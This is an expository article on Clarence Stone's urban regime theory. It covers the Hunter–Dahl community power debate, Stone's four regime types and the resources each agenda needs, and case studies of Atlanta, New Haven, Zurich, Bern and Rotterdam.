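# Types of urban regime and the resources that ambitious governing agendas need

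## What an urban regime is and why winning an election is not enough to govern

An urban regime is a lasting informal arrangement through which public officials and private groups make and carry out a city's governing decisions. The private groups are often businesses, but they can also be churches, universities, labour unions or neighbourhood organisations. Political scientists in the United States developed the idea during the 1980s, and Clarence Stone of the University of Maryland wrote its best-known version. In *Regime Politics* (1989), a study of how Atlanta governed itself from 1946 to 1988, Stone defined a regime as "the informal arrangements by which public bodies and private interests function together" to make and carry out governing decisions. *Urban Regime Theory*, a 2019 encyclopedia entry by Smith, reports a general consensus that the theory has dominated the study of American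 city government since the 1980s.

Stone used the word "regime" for something longer-lived than its everyday meaning of whoever is in power. He counted a single regime in Atlanta across four decades, under white mayors and then black ones, because the central partners stayed the same and kept cooperating in much the same way. No charter or statute establishes such an arrangement. Stone and Whelan point out in *Through A Glass Darkly* that local politics relies heavily on tacit understandings that leave little trace on paper, so a researcher who reads only the official record will miss much of it.

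### Hunter's Atlanta and Dahl's New Haven

Stone joined an argument that began in 1953, when the sociologist Floyd Hunter published *Community Power Structure*. Hunter studied Atlanta, which he called Regional City. He identified the men he believed held power there and described them starting policies in their offices, homes and clubs. They made up a small, stable group, and the public did not know how they reached their decisions. According to Domhoff's *Who Rules America?*, the finding deeply disturbed political scientists, most of whom quickly denied that power could be so concentrated in any city.

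The most influential denial came from Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he asked who actually governs when nearly every adult can vote but people hold very unequal amounts of money, knowledge and status. He studied Yale's home city of New Haven, Connecticut, and acknowledged its inequality. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, owned nearly a third of its real estate by assessed value. In 1949 one family in forty had an income of $10,000 or more, while over one in five lived on less than $1,000.

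Dahl claimed that the same people no longer held all of these advantages. Before 1840 a tiny elite in New Haven had held the wealth, social standing, education and public offices. Then industrialists took over the wealth, while the old families kept their social standing. Later, politicians from immigrant backgrounds, who had neither wealth nor standing, won office because they were popular with voters. Office gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out. Dahl called the result a system of "dispersed inequalities", and the general view that power in a democracy is divided in this way is called pluralism.

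To test it, he traced how the city reached decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Only a few people started or blocked policies directly, but most citizens had a moderate indirect influence because elected leaders constantly considered how voters were likely to react. Dahl's team also interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in various decisions, and none of them hinted at a hidden elite like the one Hunter described in Atlanta. Dahl allowed that Hunter's description might fit some other communities, and he did not think that the people ruled New Haven in any strict sense.

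The two camps argued for at least a quarter of a century. In the encyclopedia entry *Community Power Studies*, Stone thought that they had consistently talked past each other, which seems right. Dahl had good evidence that no clique ran New Haven, but a city without a clique can still leave its poorer residents with almost no say. Tracing decisions also misses the issues that never reach the point of decision, a problem that Smith credits the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz with raising in 1962. Dahl himself had noticed another difficulty. Leaders shape what voters want as well as responding to it, and he doubted that direct evidence could show how much they did of each.

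### What officials cannot do alone

In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, Stone (1993) challenged an assumption underlying Dahl's account. Pluralists assumed that a government has enough authority to carry out its leaders' policies as long as those leaders stay popular. If that were true, control of city hall would matter most, and elections would decide who governs.

Stone argued that holding office alone lets a person do relatively little, especially if they want to introduce something new. A mayor can use the city's legal powers to clear a block of land but cannot order a bank to finance the building planned for it. Officials need support even when they use compulsion. Stone thought they could use it most readily where an organised constituency backs the rule and watches whether people obey it.

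This argument depends on two conditions that Stone took as given. The first is a government substantially controlled by officials who win open, competitive elections, in a place where people can freely express competing ideas. The second is an economy in which private owners make most, but not all, investment decisions. A regime bridges the gap between the two. Without either condition, the problem would largely disappear. Officials who controlled all investment would need business partners much less, and investors who could appoint the mayor would not need to bargain with anyone who had votes. Stone granted that European governments appear to have considerably more authority than American ones, but he still thought that any liberal society leaves many essential activities in private hands, and that even a strong government needs private cooperation to rearrange them.

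The people who elect a mayor are therefore often not the people who govern alongside the mayor. Stone called the second group the governing coalition. Its members, inside and outside government, cooperate to carry out the city's agenda, which is the main set of policies the coalition exists to pursue. Campaign volunteers may have no role after the vote, while a bank president who backed the other candidate may be indispensable. Elections still matter in this account, since they decide who holds the legal powers and can end a mayor's career. But groups whose main asset is their votes are at a disadvantage. Dahl had seen the ballot as a way for disadvantaged residents to make officials respond to them, but if officials can do little on their own, their responsiveness is worth less than he supposed.

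Stone also disagreed with the pluralists about what the wealthy want from a city. The pluralist Nelson Polsby had presumed that a banker would spend his time at the bank, not manipulating community decisions. Stone replied that a downtown bank has loans, investments and trust holdings all over the city, which give it a stake in redevelopment, transport, taxes, race relations, policing and the quality of the schools. It may also hold the city's deposits and lend the city money, so it has good reason to care who governs and on what terms.

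Stone still agreed with Dahl, against Hunter, that no single group can control a modern city, though he considered this too universally true to be interesting. He also thought economics alone could not explain city policy. In *City Limits* (1981), the political scientist Paul Peterson had argued that competition for investment largely dictates what cities do, leaving little for local politics to decide. Stone agreed that cities face this pressure but thought that cities under similar pressure could respond differently, depending on which groups had formed alliances.

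### Who brought what in Atlanta

Stone developed these ideas by studying Atlanta. In 1946 the courts struck down Georgia's white primary, which had barred black voters from the party contests that mattered. A registration drive then added nearly 20,000 black voters to the rolls, enough to make up more than a quarter of the city's electorate. According to *Atlanta* (Stone, 1986), Mayor William Hartsfield saw an opportunity and took on the black community as junior partners in a coalition for economic growth and racial moderation.

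Stone described the bargain in *De quoi les villes sont-elles « capables » ?*, an interview with Desage and Mercure-Jolette for the thirtieth anniversary of his book. The white business elite wanted above all to redevelop the city's land on a huge scale. It had money, unusual unity and influence with the state governor, but few votes. Black leaders wanted an end to segregation, and in particular land and housing for a growing black population and black officers in the police department. They could deliver votes and had the support of churches, colleges and a fairly well-developed business sector. The white executives did not favour desegregation when the bargaining began, but they came to accept a good deal of it in exchange for the rebuilding programme. Over time both sides grew attached to the partnership itself and to the city's reputation for peaceful change.

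Besides money, business leaders controlled a civic network that others depended on. In a passage of the 1989 book that Stone and Whelan quote, Stone observed that anyone in Atlanta who needed credit, donations, technical expertise, endorsements or media backing would very likely end up dealing with this network around the downtown business elite. Even politicians who disliked the network could have no alternative to working with it.

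Maynard Jackson tried to govern Atlanta without an alliance with its business elite. The city had a black majority by 1970, and in 1973 Jackson became its first black mayor after a campaign that mobilised people whom the old arrangement had neglected. Pierre (1991) recounts in *Clarence N. Stone*, a review of Stone's book, that Jackson brought neighbourhoods into city planning and used his office to take on the downtown businesses. This made him more popular but risked driving away the business elite and potential investors. Stone concluded that Jackson's boldest plans failed largely because that elite and the white middle class tacitly opposed them. Jackson's successor, Andrew Young, repaired the relationship. "Politics doesn't control the world. Money does," Young said. Middle-class black residents benefited from the restored alliance, but the city's policies did little for poor black residents.

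The Jackson years are a clear example of a politician winning an election decisively and then finding that he could not govern as he had intended. But they are evidence from only one city, and Pierre thought Atlanta untypical in most respects, including its rapid growth and its even racial balance over much of the century. He also worried that if the governing coalition simply means everyone with political power, then saying that it governs tells us nothing. To be useful, the concept needs a way to tell members from non-members without looking at who got what they wanted. The Atlanta alliance has also weakened since. By 2001 Stone, in *The Atlanta Experience Re-examined*, saw it losing its ability to adapt to new problems, and Stone (2015), in *Now and Then*, described a looser governing circle in a city whose poor had become more scattered and marginal.

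### Power over and power to

Stone and Dahl disagreed partly because they had different ideas of power. For Dahl, power meant getting someone to do something they would not otherwise have done. This is "power over". Stone did not deny that it exists, but he thought it explained little about Atlanta, where neither partner could simply command the other. By joining up, they gained "power to", the ability to assemble the means to act. Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, describes this as power through interdependence and notes that it can account for failure as well as success. A mayor may be unable to improve the schools because voters elect the school board separately, the schools have their own budget, the teachers' union looks after its members and the courts oversee spending on special education. This can happen without anyone dominating the mayor,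 because control over the schools is divided.

The distinction matters for explaining what happens to people who refuse to go along. If power means control, a coalition has to spend money, favours or effort to get its way when a neighbourhood group resists its plans. Overcoming a stubborn enough group takes more than it is worth, which is why pluralists expected power to stay dispersed. Stone drew attention to what the group loses by resisting. A working coalition produces things such as jobs, contracts and new school buildings, which it can share or hold back, so a group that stays outside goes without them.

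So outsiders have a reason to seek admission, although insiders may demand too much in return. Insiders have a reason to stay, since they have slowly learned to cooperate and would have to start again with anyone new. Members with little to offer tend to get what Stone called "small opportunities", meaning particular projects or individual benefits, with no real voice in the main direction of policy. A coalition can therefore involve both kinds of power. It may form only to get something done, and the people it leaves out may still experience it as domination.

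Stone also argued that what people want depends partly on what seems achievable. Few people join a cause that looks hopeless, so goals with the means already at hand attract support that worthier goals without them do not. On his reading, New Haven's mayor favoured redevelopment partly because he could get it done. If this is right, a city's stated priorities are poor evidence of what its residents would choose if other things looked possible.

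The weak point of this account is that such power is hard to measure. An analyst can observe one side defeating another in a council vote much more easily than an alliance that never formed because another had already taken its place. Stone conceded in *Community Power Studies* that power at this level is hardly visible except over a long run of events and in comparison with what might have happened instead.

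### From one city to four types

The 1989 book explained how one coalition held together. In the 1993 article, Stone turned that explanation into a way of comparing cities. He argued that a city's policies depend on who belongs to the governing coalition, how its members relate to one another, and what resources they bring. A resource here is anything an agenda needs that someone can supply or withhold, such as investment money, legal authority, expertise or organised public support. Stone reasoned that a coalition must be able to mobilise resources that match its agenda, so he sorted regimes into four types by how hard their agendas are to carry out: maintenance, development, middle-class progressive and lower-class opportunity. He regarded the first three as well documented in research on American cities and the fourth as at least partly hypothetical.

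Stone designed the scheme for cities in the United States, because differences in central government, national policy and party systems make it very complicated to compare localities across countries. Even within the United States, he wrote, the types "represent simplifications". He meant them to show what a change of policy would require, not to describe particular places. A city that straddles two of the types would therefore not seriously challenge his argument, but a coalition that carried out a demanding agenda for years with very few resources would.

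## How the agenda determines the resources and partners a coalition needs

Stone linked ambition to resources in one sentence of the 1993 article. To be viable, he wrote, a governing coalition "must be able to mobilize resources commensurate with its main policy agenda". Lambelet (2019), in *Filling in the Resource Gap of Urban Regime Analysis*, calls this rule the "iron law", a name taken from a 1995 chapter by the political scientist Gerry Stoker. In *Reflections on Regime Politics From Governing Coalition to Urban Political Order* (2015), Stone still thought that resources had to be commensurate with goals, though he no longer saw much reason to expect a stable and cohesive governing coalition in today's cities.

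The rule is based on the view that private partners mostly take part in governing because they want particular things done. If the coalition cannot do those things, they lose interest and leave, and someone else can rebuild the coalition around different aims. A finished project reassures its backers and may attract others who want something similar.

*Using the Urban Regime Framework to Study Processes of Urban Governance* (Van Ostaaijen, 2024) describes a Dutch coalition that broke down in roughly this way. Between 2005 and 2010, the regional board of Arnhem–Nijmegen and its municipalities agreed to build 26,000 homes. The board had money and legal powers over housing, which helped it to steer the municipalities. Around 2010 the national government took away some of both, just as the board was trying to persuade the municipalities to build less after the financial crisis. Many of them stopped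 listening and pursued their own plans. The case fits the rule but isn't a clean test of it, because the board lost resources just as its agenda became less attractive. Van Ostaaijen also thought that the board had done too little to build trust while times were good.

The partners a coalition needs depend on what it is trying to do. In a 2005 article that van Ostaaijen quotes, Stone argued that the problem at hand determines who has to take part and that no group is always necessary. He was rejecting the view, held by many scholars because business was so central in Atlanta, that every urban regime must include business. In Rotterdam, for example, a new mayor wanted a tougher safety policy in 2001, but he had neither an electoral mandate nor a council majority behind him, and he could not direct the necessary money to it. In 2002 a new party won over a third of the vote on that issue and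 formed a majority with two others. The new coalition moved about €100 million into safety over four years and brought in the police and the district attorney. Business leaders hardly figure in the story, presumably because they controlled little that a policing agenda needed.

Stone used "viable" to mean both that a coalition gets its agenda done and that it stays together, but a coalition can do one without the other. Resources directly affect whether it can carry out the agenda. A coalition that lacks them will break up only if disappointed partners leave, and the value of an established partnership may keep them in. Stone also set no time limit, so it is unclear whether a coalition that has achieved nothing for five years but still meets every month counts against the rule. The rule becomes circular if an analyst decides after a failure that the coalition must have lacked resources, because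 no case could then prove it wrong. A fair test needs an estimate of what the agenda required that does not depend on the outcome.

### Four levels of difficulty

Stone also drew the rule as a diagram, with the difficulty of the governing task on the horizontal axis and the level of resources on the vertical axis. A regime is viable where the two match. The table below lists the diagram's contents and the resources he named in the text for each type of regime.

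| Regime type | Governing task | Level of resources | What the agenda requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Routine service delivery | Low | Periodic approval from voters, with no large private contribution |
| Development | Coordination of institutional elites | Low intermediate | Legal authority, private investment money, development expertise, links within the business sector, and public funds for subsidies |
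| Middle-class progressive | Complex regulation | High intermediate | Everything that development needs, plus the organisational capacity to inform, mobilise and involve citizens |
| Lower-class opportunity | Mass mobilisation | High | Everything that a progressive agenda needs, plus a capacity for mass involvement in supporting and using the programmes, and probably funding or other help from outside the city |

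"Institutional elites" are the people who run banks, corporations, universities and public agencies. The most important legal authority for development is eminent domain, the power to take private land for a public purpose in return for compensation.

The list is cumulative because the more ambitious agendas still depend on investment. A city that wants developers to pay for affordable housing needs developers who want to build there. It also needs citizens who understand the trade-offs and will keep backing the rules when developers complain. An opportunity agenda also needs poor residents to believe that the new training and jobs are real and to take them up in large numbers.

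In the passages that describe the governing tasks of progressive and opportunity regimes, Stone also named the additional resources they need. Lambelet is therefore mistaken in writing that Stone specified the necessary resources only for development regimes. Lambelet's summary of Stone's list for development regimes also leaves out business links and public funds. But his complaint has some force, because "the capacity to involve citizens" is much harder to recognise than a loan or a building permit, and Stone did not explain how a researcher could tell whether a city had enough of it.

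The diagram's claim that more difficult agendas need more resources is close to true by definition, because Stone offered no measure of difficulty independent of the resources a task needs and the trouble of bringing them together. His placement of real agendas on the scale could turn out to be wrong, especially his claim that a progressive agenda needs everything a development agenda needs and more. That seems right for affordable housing paid for by developers. It's less obvious for historic preservation, which Stone put in the same category. A city could protect its old buildings largely by refusing permits, which would take legal authority and loyal voters but not much investment.

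Moving up the scale can also mean giving up a passive public. Stone thought that development goes most smoothly when the public isn't involved, and that officials often shield development from popular control for this reason. Progressive agendas, however, need an attentive public. A coalition used to settling matters privately among a dozen executives can't simply add informed citizens to its resources, because they may object to the way it works.

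### A simple formal version

Stone stated the rule only in words, but it can be reconstructed as a simple formula. Let n(A, r) be the amount of resource r that agenda A needs, and let s(i, r) be the amount that partner i can supply. A coalition can carry out A if, for every resource r that A needs, the sum of s(i, r) over its members is at least n(A, r).

A coalition needs enough of every resource its agenda requires. If the agenda requires legal authority, a coalition without it will fail even with ten times the money it needs. In practice, some resources can substitute for others. A city can spend money on consultants to gain expertise, for example, but a mayor can't legally buy the consent of voters.

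Computer scientists study a very similar problem. *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games* (Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat, 2011) uses a model that Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne introduced in 2006. Each agent starts with certain amounts of various resources, each goal uses up certain amounts, and a coalition can achieve a set of goals if its pooled resources cover the total. The model does not include cities, and it has a second condition that matters below.

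An example with invented numbers illustrates what the reconstruction implies. A city has four possible partners, which can supply three resources between them. City hall can supply 2 units of legal authority and 2 of money, and a bank can supply 5 of money. A neighbourhood federation can supply 3 units of citizen organisation, and a network of churches can supply 3 of citizen organisation and 1 of money. For simplicity, "citizen organisation" covers both the citizen involvement and the mass involvement on Stone's list.

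| Agenda | Authority needed | Money needed | Citizen organisation needed | Smallest sufficient coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 1 | 2 | 0 | City hall (1 partner) |
| Development | 2 | 6 | 0 | City hall and the bank (2) |
| Progressive | 2 | 6 | 3 | City hall, the bank, and either the federation or the churches (3) |
| Opportunity | 2 | 8 | 6 | All four partners (4) |

Each agenda needs at least as much of every resource as any less ambitious one, so any group that can meet the requirements of one agenda can also meet those of a less ambitious one. The smallest sufficient coalition therefore cannot shrink as ambition rises. For example, if three partners are enough for the progressive agenda, the same three are enough for development, so the smallest coalition for development has at most three members.

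This result does not mean that the coalition has to grow. If the example also includes a university with 5 units of money and 3 of citizen organisation, city hall and the university can carry out the progressive agenda without the bank, which had seemed indispensable. The smallest coalition then has two members under either the development or the progressive agenda. The number of partners a city needs depends on how resources are distributed among potential partners, because one partner with several kinds of resources can replace several specialists.

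The added resources are not necessarily scarcer, either. Suppose that twenty neighbourhood groups could each supply the citizen organisation that the progressive agenda needs, while only one bank could supply the money for development. The resource added at the second level would then be hard to obtain, and the one added at the third would be easy. Stone thought that in American cities, by contrast, business money was fairly easy to bring in for development, while organised mass support among poor residents was very hard to create. He may well have been right, but this is an empirical claim about who holds which resources, so arithmetic cannot settle it.

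The "never shrink" result also assumes that every partner will help with every agenda. In Chitnis and colleagues' model, by contrast, a coalition succeeds only if it has the resources for its goals and each member gets at least one goal it wants. Suppose city hall wants to repair neighbourhood parks, which takes 5 units of money, and has 2 units of its own. The bank has no interest in parks, so city hall has to collect the other 3 units from three merchants' associations that can spare 1 each. If city hall adds a riverfront hotel district, the total cost rises to 7. The bank wants the hotels and contributes its 5 units, so the more ambitious agenda needs only two partners, where the parks alone needed four.

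This picture of American redevelopment seems exaggerated but broadly fair. A big project can be easier to arrange than a small one if it gives a rich partner a reason to take part.

Chitnis and colleagues also call a resource "necessary" for a coalition if every set of goals that would succeed for the coalition requires some of it. They compare such a resource to a player with a veto, and note that if it is scarce, whoever has it becomes important. In the invented city, all four agendas require legal authority and only city hall has any, so city hall belongs to every coalition. The bank's position depends entirely on whether anyone else could put up the money. Asking which members the others could replace therefore reveals more about power than counting members does.

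The reconstruction leaves out trust and the other relationships among the partners. It also treats the supplies as fixed, although an agenda can change how much partners are willing to offer as well as how much it needs from them. For example, a bank that would put 5 units into an office tower might put in only 2 if the city insists on cheap flats and a public inspection.

### How feasibility shapes what people want

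The agenda shapes the coalition, but the resources already available also influence which goals people adopt if, as Stone argued, people favour goals that look achievable. He assumed that most people respond to what is familiar and concrete but also want to belong to something larger than themselves.

A cause gains supporters because it looks achievable, and their support makes it more achievable. Leaders can start this process by persuading people that the time has come, which is why Stone saw leadership as more than explaining why a goal is good. But a cause that already has money and organisation behind it begins with a large advantage.

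Money is a particularly useful resource because it suits almost any project, its owner can move it from one purpose to another, and it often brings results straight away. It also requires little trust, so near-strangers can do business with it. Once people in a city are used to making deals of this kind, the next deal is easier. Cooperating around profit is easier than cooperating around most other things, and Stone suggested that this may explain the influence of business better than the theory that everyone has absorbed business values.

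He reinterpreted the New Haven case using this argument. The redevelopment programme displaced about a fifth of the city's population and met substantial opposition, so a vague public wish for a better city can't fully explain its survival. A few partners with ample resources could carry it out, and federal urban renewal money gave them a strong reason to work together. No comparable federal money was available to a coalition with different plans. Redevelopment also produced many more selective incentives than school reform does. These are benefits, such as contracts and jobs, that go only to those who cooperate.

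By the same reasoning, the biggest contributors have the most influence. A cause changes as it gathers support, and its backers have more reason to adjust it for someone who can pay for half of it than for someone who can bring a dozen volunteers. This can happen without bribes or threats. The goals of people with ample resources look practical from the start, and other people's goals get scaled back to fit.

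Stone used suburbs to illustrate how the setting affects which goals are achievable. A corporate manager may support downtown building projects as an executive and put good schools first as a suburban parent. Stone thought that many suburbs give education top priority because they have the tax revenue, parents' associations already exist, and residents believe that schooling is worthwhile. This account is plausible, but Stone gave no data for it. Another possible explanation is that people who care a lot about schools move to suburbs that have good ones.

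Stone called his ideas about motivation preliminary and did not think feasibility explains everything. Martin Luther King gave up comfort and safety for a cause that offered him little material reward, which Stone attributed to the size and nobility of the cause. A hard goal can therefore still attract people if it matters enough to them.

If he was right about preferences, the matching rule becomes harder to test. When coalitions choose goals they have the resources to pursue, ambitious agendas will go with well-resourced coalitions, even if no coalition ever collapsed from overreaching. Agendas beyond any coalition's resources will mostly be missing from the record because hardly anyone took them up. The pattern alone therefore can't establish that a mismatch destroys coalitions. Cases in which a coalition attempted more than it could manage would be far more informative.

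### Who supplied what in Zurich and Bern

Lambelet, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, sought to specify the resources that Stone had described only loosely. He studied major building projects in Zurich and Bern since about 2000, using council minutes, press reports, voting documents and 24 interviews with politicians, officials, business representatives and others involved. He tracked land, law, money, expertise and democratic support. Land includes leases and other rights to use a site. Law means the ability to use a legal rule, as a city does when it zones land or a neighbour does when appealing to a court. Democratic support means the ability to win an election, a council vote or a popular ballot.

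In Lambelet's terms, an exchange takes place when each side gives the other access to something that only it had controlled. Partners can also pool a resource, for example by paying for a station together. Lambelet spoke of a regime only if the same pattern appeared in several major projects.

Zurich's main partner was SBB, the Swiss railway company, which owned almost all the land around the main station. Planning for earlier, unsuccessful schemes in the area had cost 80 million Swiss francs between 1969 and 2001. After the 2002 elections, SBB and the city government quickly agreed on a new business district called Europaallee, with room for 6,000 workplaces. The city let SBB build 322,300 square metres of floor space, 22 per cent more than the zoning law would normally allow, and gave up tax revenue on the increased value of the land. In return, SBB paid for all the construction, including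 streets and squares that the city would normally have funded. It also agreed to hold an architectural competition for every building, with city planners on the juries.

The city's other contribution was political. Left-wing parties held a majority on the council and wanted more housing, so SBB raised the housing share in two buildings from 20 to 40 per cent. It did so with a hotel and a luxury residence for older people, both of which counted as housing under cantonal law. The council then approved the plan unanimously. Local residents forced a referendum, and 65.5 per cent of voters backed the project in September 2006. SBB and the city later cooperated in a similar way on four more projects.

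In Bern the city government started from a much stronger position, because public bodies own 64 per cent of the city's land and the municipality alone owns 22 per cent. For Wankdorf-City, an office district for 5,000 workers, the municipality rezoned its own plots to allow denser building. It put the plans to voters early, together with its funding for a new railway station, and 86 per cent approved in February 2003. It then leased the land to SBB and the construction firm Losinger-Marazzi. The companies paid for the buildings, and the municipality paid for roads, squares and utilities.

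| Resource | Zurich | Bern |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Private partner | City government |
| Law | Both together | City government |
| Money | Private partner | Both together |
| Planning expertise | Both together | City government |
| Construction expertise | Private partner | Private partner |
| Democratic support | City government | City government |

Lambelet called Zurich a PRIVATE-public regime and Bern a PUBLIC-private one, with the capitals marking the stronger side. In Zurich the railway, SBB, largely decided where and how fast to build, and the two partners agreed on a deal before the council and voters had a say. In Bern the city won its ballot first and could then set terms that investors could only accept or reject. Lambelet counted SBB as private, although the Swiss federal government owns all of it, because its property division has to make a profit.

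Two of his five resources differ from Stone's list. Stone does not list land separately, perhaps because he took private ownership for granted. Democratic support is also harder to secure in Switzerland, where residents can force a popular vote on a building plan. An American development regime, as Stone described it, only needs the public not to vote its officials out. In Zurich, money and land near the station were not enough to get anything built during decades of planning, which shows how much this difference can matter.

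Lambelet argued from these cases that researchers should sort regimes by their patterns of exchange instead of their agendas. Both coalitions put growth first, and both later added goals such as parks, affordable housing or consultation with residents, largely to secure ballot victories. He thought the agendas had become too similar and too blurred to distinguish the types, while the exchanges remained clearly different.

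He is right that the agenda alone does not show which side has the upper hand. In the formal version's terms, Zurich and Bern had roughly the same needs but very different supplies, and the side that already owned the land had the upper hand. But both coalitions pursued growth, so comparing them can't show that agendas matter less than exchanges. That would require a comparison with cities that pursued other agendas.

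His own evidence from Bern suggests that the two are hard to separate. In 2004 voters rejected a plan to build on green land at Viererfeld, on the edge of the city, even though the municipality usually had little trouble with land or law. A revised plan in 2016 for 1,100 homes, half of them affordable, and a public park won with 53 per cent of the vote. The city had to change its proposal to get voters' approval, the one resource it lacked.

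## Maintenance and development regimes: routine services and deals among elites

A maintenance regime keeps up routine services, such as street repairs and rubbish collection, and otherwise leaves the city as it is. This is easier than pursuing new projects, because a city government that proposes nothing new rarely has to ask voters for approval. In Bern, for example, voters could stop the city from building on green land.

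Stone thought that a maintenance regime requires very little of anybody. Residents need only vote occasionally to re-elect officials, often because they keep taxes low. Residents can be sceptical or indifferent, because nobody wants them to do anything differently. Business leaders can mostly ignore city hall.

Low taxes are usually popular, so it's a bit surprising that maintenance regimes aren't more common. Stone attributed this to their rewards, which are as small as their demands. Business owners have to be content with the city as it is, even if it is declining, and officials give up the chance to make a name for themselves. He thought that running such a regime appeals mostly to people who are happy in a small world of friends and neighbours. Richard Lee, who became mayor of New Haven in 1954, was not one of them. "I made up my mind that I wasn't going to be an ordinary mayor," he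 later said, as quoted in *Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven*.

Maintenance regimes used to be more common. After the Second World War, cars and new suburbs drew residents and shoppers away from city centres, so leaving things alone became riskier for downtown businesses. Stone and Whelan describe how reform-minded executives in Chicago, Boston, Pittsburgh and elsewhere joined forces with the patronage politicians they had long fought. The federal government also began offering cities money to clear slums. As Smith notes, the programme was national, and most large and medium-sized cities formed alliances somewhat like Atlanta's to get a share of the money.

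The evidence on maintenance regimes is thin. Stone named New Haven as an example of a development regime but gave no example of a city with a maintenance regime. De Socio (2007), in *Business community structures and urban regimes*, offers some indirect support. The study recorded which major organisations in 24 American cities shared board members, and found three typical mixes of businesses and social organisations. One mix fitted descriptions of "caretaker" regimes, another name for maintenance regimes, and the other two fitted development and progressive regimes. The cities generally matched the types that earlier case studies had given them. Caretaker cities may well have a recognisable kind of business community, but a correlation can't show how those cities are governed.

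A city where nothing gets built may also have leaders who tried to build and failed. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, officials had a redevelopment programme, but small property owners worried about their taxes vetoed it in a referendum. Stone mentions the case in one sentence, citing 1987 research by Sanders. The vote presumably left the city with routine services for the time being, although its leaders had wanted redevelopment. New Haven just before Lee became mayor looks superficially similar. Its renewal programme was at a standstill in 1953, although planners and business leaders had been working on it for over a decade.

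### How a development deal comes together

A development regime tries to change how a city uses its land, either to promote growth or to slow a decline. Private investors will put money into a run-down district only if they believe it can change, so they may wait for the city to buy and clear the land, build roads or offer other subsidies. But the city doesn't want to clear land that nobody will build on.

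The federal urban renewal programme gave cities a way around this problem. A city set up a redevelopment agency, which chose an area and labelled it a slum. The agency then looked for a private institution willing to buy the cleared land, since it could not apply for federal help without one. Once it had the money, it bought the properties, using eminent domain against owners who refused to sell, and demolished the buildings. It then sold the land to the private buyer, who built something new. If the sale brought in less than the city had spent, public money covered the difference, which subsidised the buyer.

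Very few people have to agree for a development project to work. The mayor, the head of the agency, a federal official, a banker and the buyer each control an organisation and can commit its resources with a signature. Stone argued that if such people agree, a project can go ahead even against significant opposition. Settling on a shared vision isn't especially hard for them, and they don't have to spread the benefits widely to hold the deal together. Improving a city's schools is much harder, because thousands of teachers, parents and children have to change what they do every day.

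Residents of the area supply nothing that the deal needs, so their main power is to stop it, and the deal is easier to carry out when the public is passive. The damage also tends to fall on a few neighbourhoods, while the rest of the city sees only the announcement and the architect's drawings. Mayors learned to attach their names to the announcement and keep away from the details. Some mayors still became unpopular over development, and Stone mentions Kevin White of Boston as an example.

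Selective incentives help to deal with the remaining opponents. Suppose a project threatens 400 households and 50 shops. All of them would gain if it collapsed, including those who never came to a meeting, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. The city can offer a contract to one builder, jobs to the members of a union and a new school to a neighbourhood whose leaders are wavering. Everyone who accepts then has something to lose if the project fails. The school can work as a selective incentive for a local leader who wants credit for bringing it in, but not for the parents, whose children can attend whether or not they supported the project.

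These benefits are easy to divide, so people can share in them without agreeing about race, ideology or what the city should look like in thirty years. Developers' profits can also pay for politicians' campaigns. Because a development agenda consists of separate projects, a city that loses a fight over one can redesign it or move on to the next. Kalamazoo's opponents got around these advantages by voting on the programme as a whole.

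### New Haven under Richard Lee

Before he became mayor, Lee did public relations for the city's two most important private partners, first the Chamber of Commerce (the main business association) and then Yale University. He lost the 1951 election by two votes and won in 1953 by about 3,500.

The first project was Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between Yale's campus and the hospital and medical school. Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* traces the plan back to 1943, when Maurice Rotival, a visiting planning professor at Yale, proposed turning the area over to institutions. In 1951 the redevelopment agency asked Yale whether it would buy the land, and Yale was interested because it needed student housing. Its president, Whitney Griswold, later told Dahl that federal rules required a firm private bid, and that the mayor had repeatedly testified that the Oak Street project would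 have died without Yale's bid.

The plan also depended on a new road from the coastal turnpike into downtown. State highway officials saw no traffic reason for it and doubted that downtown could be saved. The city refused to pay anything. Lee and his aides argued with the highway department while local lawyers and business leaders lobbied the legislature, and eventually the state paid for the whole road.

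| What Oak Street needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| A plan | Rotival and the city's planners |
| A private buyer, so that the city could apply for federal money | Yale |
| Money to buy and clear the land | Mainly the federal government |
| Legal power to take the land | The city |
| A road into downtown | The state of Connecticut |
| New housing | A local developer and his partners from outside the city |

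Yale made the bid but never built the housing. The local developer and his partners complained to federal administrators that the bidding was rigged, and they got the site themselves, which embarrassed and angered Yale. So the project needed a credible buyer, but after the application that buyer did not have to be Yale.

Lee also had to get around his city council, the board of aldermen. Stone and Whelan explain that he made the redevelopment agency answerable to himself rather than to the aldermen. He could do this because federal and foundation grants provided most of the agency's funding, so the aldermen had little money to withhold. But he failed to win approval for a new city charter, and his authority over much of the rest of city government stayed limited.

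New Haven's schools, for example, depended on a Board of Finance whose members came overwhelmingly from business. According to Domhoff, the aldermen could raise the board's proposed tax rate but not lower it, and could cut its spending estimates but not increase them. Many business leaders lived in the suburbs or used private schools, and their main interest in the city's schools was keeping the cost down. New Haven thus combined one of the country's most ambitious development programmes with something close to maintenance in its school budget, which makes it hard to assign a whole city to one of Stone's types.

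To give the programme public backing, Lee appointed a Citizens Action Commission of bankers, industrialists, labour leaders and Yale figures. He boasted that it had "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven". But it mostly approved what his staff proposed, and Dahl and Domhoff agree that it was largely for show. It was probably useful because people who might have led the opposition had already lent their names to the programme.

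### Who was in charge?

Dahl emphasised the role of the mayor, Lee. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, he wrote that Lee had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit, organize, plan, negotiate, bargain, threaten" to get support from business leaders and everyone else. Those leaders had been unable to agree on a programme even under a Republican mayor who wanted their backing. In Dahl's view, voters had a latent wish for a better city and Lee was skilful enough to act on it.

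Domhoff interprets the case in almost the opposite way. He found the minutes of a lunch on 19 November 1953, about two weeks after the election, at which five officers of the Chamber of Commerce explained the entire renewal programme to Lee and promised him their full cooperation. The officers had worried beforehand that they might have to persuade him to support it. Domhoff also has a simpler explanation for why work began under Lee. It had to wait until a state court decided whether the renewal law was constitutional, the state settled who would pay for the road, and Congress revised the federal programme, which it did in 1954. A different mayor would have benefited from the same decisions.

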